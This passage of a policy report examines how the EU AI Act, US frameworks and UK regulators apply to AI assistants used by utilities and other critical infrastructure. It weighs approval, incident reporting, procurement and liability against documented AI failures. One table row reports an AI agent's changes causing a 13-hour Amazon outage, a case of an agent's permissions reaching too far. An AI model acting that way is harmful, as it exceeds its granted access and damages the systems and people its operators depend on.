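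| UK: sector regulators | Whatever each industry's own law allows, such as a nuclear safety case | Operators | Long before modern AI |

### Europe's duties and their postponement

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list in its Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

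The duties are in Articles 8 to 27, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, document the design, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is. The operator must follow the instructions, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee the system.

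The Act sets no maximum error rate, and for infrastructure systems the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside examiner. A utility would therefore receive an accuracy figure that the provider measured on questions of its own choosing. The public does not have even that for the nuclear industry's AI assistants.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the date was moved because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready on time, which had made compliance harder than expected.

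The standards are still mostly unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Suppliers that follow the standard can presume they meet the Act's article on quality management. A good quality system makes proper testing more likely, but a utility can't learn from it how many wrong answers to expect.

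The duties will now start in December 2027, even if the remaining standards are late. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that a system already in service by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities, including many water utilities. A high-risk system that a private utility installed in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, unless a later change, such as a new language model, counted as significant. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell before they have to produce the evidence.

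### Why the invented assistant may fall outside the Act

If the utility is in the EU, its lawyers would first ask whether the assistant is a safety component. Under the new definition, given in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

The assistant doesn't meet the first condition, because the provider determines the intended purpose and this provider sells a lookup tool. A new clause also excludes systems used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but the next clause brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Whether that clause applies depends on which questions the utility lets the assistant answer, since a wrong chlorine dose could endanger people in a way that a wrong form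 number could not.

The supplier's lawyers could reply that the AI does not act on the water directly, because an operator decides what to do with its answer. *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure, people or property. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow, because a system has to meet several conditions at once. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as excluding functions that only inform.

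The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a help site, gives examples on both sides of the line.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Live translation between a transport control centre and drivers | AI that answers from a technical user guide for network maintenance |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Anomaly detection that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage |

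The user guide example closely resembles the invented assistant, although the Commission lists it under digital infrastructure, not water. The example is hard to reconcile with the translation one, because in both cases software gives text to a person who acts on it, and a misquoted pressure limit can do as much harm as a mistranslated instruction to a driver.

The Commission's reasons for excluding the outage warning are also incomplete. It says the warning is one precaution among several, that the grid can run safely without it, and that a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed faults, which the agencies' fictional assessment of a generator tool also omits. And a grid that can run safely without the tool today may not be able to in five years if the company has cut the inspections or staff that used to find the same faults.

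These examples do not settle the law, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human decision. Cuatrecasas says a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. On that reading, a system that opens the manual at the right page could qualify, but one that advises an operator to lower the chlorine dose could not. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment.

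The utility could also take on the provider's duties under the Act if it used the assistant for chlorine questions when the supplier had sold it for parts and pumps. Those duties pass to an operator that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original supplier normally then has to hand over its documentation, disclose known ways the system fails and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Most suppliers will surely put that sentence in their terms. The utility would then have to prove that the assistant was safe without the material it needed to do so.

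According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the new clauses on user assistance and on dangerous failures don't apply until 2 August 2028. The infrastructure duties would start eight months earlier, so lawyers would at first have to interpret the definition without the two clauses meant to clarify it.

If the assistant does fall outside the high-risk category, the rules require very little of the utility. It must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", but since the Omnibus it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level, or any particular level. Training alone doesn't eliminate automation bias, so even the original duty would have been a weak safeguard.

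### Laws aimed at model developers

News about AI regulation often concerns the companies that build the most capable models, whose obligations are separate from what a utility has to prove. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

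Pressure of this kind may improve the model inside the utility's assistant. But the developer doesn't know that the utility left a 2011 manual among the documents the assistant searches, or that the night shift catches fewer errors than the day shift. A developer could comply with every rule and still have no evidence about either problem.

### The United States

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, operators and others. A presidential order had also told the agencies responsible for each sector to assess the risks of AI, according to CSET, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary from September 2026, still recommends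 that organisations align with the framework, but also warns against rigid checklists.

NIST's planned guidance for infrastructure will be voluntary too. Sheh and Stanley say in their April 2026 concept note that it will point operators to "practices to consider". Their examples of trustworthy systems include diagnostic assistants whose reasons an auditor can trace, and optimisation software that loses performance gradually and alerts a supervisor when conditions turn bad. The guidance is also meant to help operators tell suppliers what they need, so its main effect may come through contracts. The general framework it builds on is under revision, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

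Homeland Security also set up a body called ANCHOR-CI in July 2026. According to CyberScoop, it lets CISA quickly convene infrastructure companies to discuss emerging cyber threats. That power does not extend to demanding test results. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, told CyberScoop it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would be an improvement.

Individual industries have binding rules, but most of these cover results rather than the tools used to achieve them. Grid companies must follow reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and a federal commission approves, and they can be fined for violations. If an AI system recommends switching off a line and the next line overloads, the company is responsible, just as it would be if an engineer had made the recommendation. But the company generally doesn't need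 a regulator's permission to start using the AI system.

The FAA does require approval in advance for aircraft, so a manufacturer has to show that flight software is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. The agency published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in 2024. But an AI assistant that helps mechanics search a maintenance manual isn't part of the aircraft. The mechanic has to follow the manufacturer's instructions and sign for the work, so the law relies on her to notice a wrong answer, as the invented utility relies on its operators.

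### Britain's missing information

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government has left AI to existing regulators, each working under its own industry's law. A nuclear operator that wanted AI to perform a safety function would have to justify it in its safety case, but a water company that bought an AI assistant for reading manuals would face no comparable requirement.

British regulators also have trouble finding out what operators have installed. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports "limited visibility" of where operators use AI, how heavily they rely on it and whether they could recover from a failure. RAND is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor this, studying energy and water in detail and food and telecommunications in less depth.

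RAND's project separates how much an organisation uses AI, what makes that use fragile, and how well the organisation could cope if the AI failed. Measuring these separately makes sense because a company may use a lot of AI safely if it keeps a working fallback. RAND is still developing its indicators. In the meantime, a regulator could require each operator to list the AI systems whose output its staff act on, so that the regulator knows which systems to ask for proof about. Operators need this list anyway to run their own drills, so compiling it would add little work.

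### The argument for acting early

Pendleton and colleagues address their recommendations to the US federal government, the states, companies and private bodies, and argue for acting before AI is embedded. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They also think enough money is being invested in AI to cover the cost of safeguards.

They also point out that data centres in turn depend on electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid company might, for example, rely on a cloud-based assistant to help restore power after a blackout that has also cut off the assistant's data centre. A test of the assistant's accuracy would not reveal this problem, but a regulator could find it by requiring the company to run a restoration drill without the assistant.

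Industry groups largely agree there is a problem. Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, reports that five separately written sector reviews all found organisations, even the most capable, adopting AI faster than they were putting governance in place. He still prefers a market-based approach to heavier regulation. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, but it mostly covers attackers' use of AI, not errors by operators' own AI.

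### The case against new duties

People who oppose AI-specific rules argue that existing ones already cover what matters. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends focusing on the features that create risk and favouring an industry's own regulations over blanket requirements. For example, drinking-water law limits the chlorine in the supply no matter how the operator chose the dose, so a separate AI rule might only add paperwork.

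The EU has accepted part of this argument. The Omnibus allows the Commission to relax AI Act duties for some regulated products, such as medical devices, where product law already gives equal or better protection. This power doesn't cover the Annex III list, so it wouldn't help a water utility.

The burden on small operators is a serious objection too. Testing the invented assistant against its target takes about 30,000 checked answers and $150,000 in wages, whatever the utility's size. A small utility whose staff ask 200 questions a month would need more than twelve years to collect the answers and, saving $1,200 a month, more than ten years to recover the cost. Requiring the full test from every utility would in practice ban the assistant from small towns, including those where one overworked person runs the whole system and might benefit most.

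Pooling tests would remove much of the burden. If 50 small utilities shared one test of the same assistant, each would pay $3,000. They would still have to check their own manuals and how often their own staff catch the assistant's errors, but a few hundred questions would be enough to find a large problem.

The argument from existing rules works well when the harm is easy to measure and soon visible, as a chlorine overdose is if the utility has a reliable sensor, but not when nobody can see the failure. The South Yorkshire surgery already had a duty to meet patients' communication needs, but nobody had to test its AI receptionist against that duty before installing it, and the system couldn't understand a stroke patient.

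### What each lever would have caught

The main ways a government can get more proof are to require approval before use, require operators to report incidents, and use purchasing terms and liability for harm. The table gives judgments about what would probably have happened if each had been applied to the failures described in earlier sections.

| Failure | Approval before use | Incident reporting | Procurement and liability |
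|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of cases at Michigan | Yes, with a local test | Unlikely, since staff didn't know which cases it had missed | Yes, if the contract required a silent trial |
| Whisper invented sentences in transcripts | Yes, if testers compared transcripts with recordings | Only the inventions that somebody noticed | Partly, by requiring the supplier to keep the audio |
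| The AI receptionist failed a stroke patient | Yes, with a few dozen test calls | Only after a patient had suffered | Yes, if the contract set a standard for unclear speech |
| A Tennessee hospital's software didn't flag stolen fentanyl | Perhaps, with planted discrepancies | Only after someone discovered the theft | Perhaps, if the contract required regular tests |
| An Amazon system went down for 13 hours after an AI agent's changes | Only if the reviewer examined the agent's permissions | Too late for Amazon, but useful to others | Unlikely, since Amazon was using its own tool |

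Approval does best, but only because the table assumes a real test at the place of use. A regulator that judged the sepsis model only on the supplier's documents would have seen Epic's figures of 76% to 83% and probably approved it. The AI Act's self-assessment for infrastructure has the same weakness. The cases are also a biased sample, because researchers and journalists mostly found failures that a simple test could have exposed. Rarer failures may still be undiscovered.

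Reporting is much better suited to rare failures. A single utility that expects a serious accident once in 21 years, as in the earlier example, learns almost nothing from its own record. If 50 similar utilities used the same assistant, one of them would have such an accident about every five months. A shared reporting system could identify the cause after the first accident and warn the other 49. Aviation has long learned from accidents this way.

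The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty doesn't apply to the invented assistant if it isn't high-risk. The duty also wouldn't normally cover a near miss, such as a wrong dose that an operator caught at the last moment. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so a rule that left them out would waste most of the available evidence. A reporting duty also needs a logging duty, because an operator can't report an error it has no record of.

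Procurement is the only one of the three levers that an operator can use without a new law. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future*, in discussing public institutions under stress, notes that buyers can demand conditions before a system is embedded and that this is "far harder" afterwards. A small utility has little bargaining power over a large AI company, but 50 utilities buying together might well obtain a fixed model version, notice of updates and a local trial. A government that funds water projects could also make those terms a condition of its funding.

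Liability gives operators a reason to ask for such terms. In the earlier example, an assistant that was bad for the town looked profitable only because the utility paid a tenth of the cost of an accident. If the utility had to pay the whole cost, its managers would want the tests themselves. But an injured resident would first have to show that a wrong answer caused the harm. She probably couldn't do that without a log of what the assistant told the operator, and a utility that feared being sued would have a reason not to keep one. A liability rule would therefore have to be paired with a law requiring the utility to keep the log.
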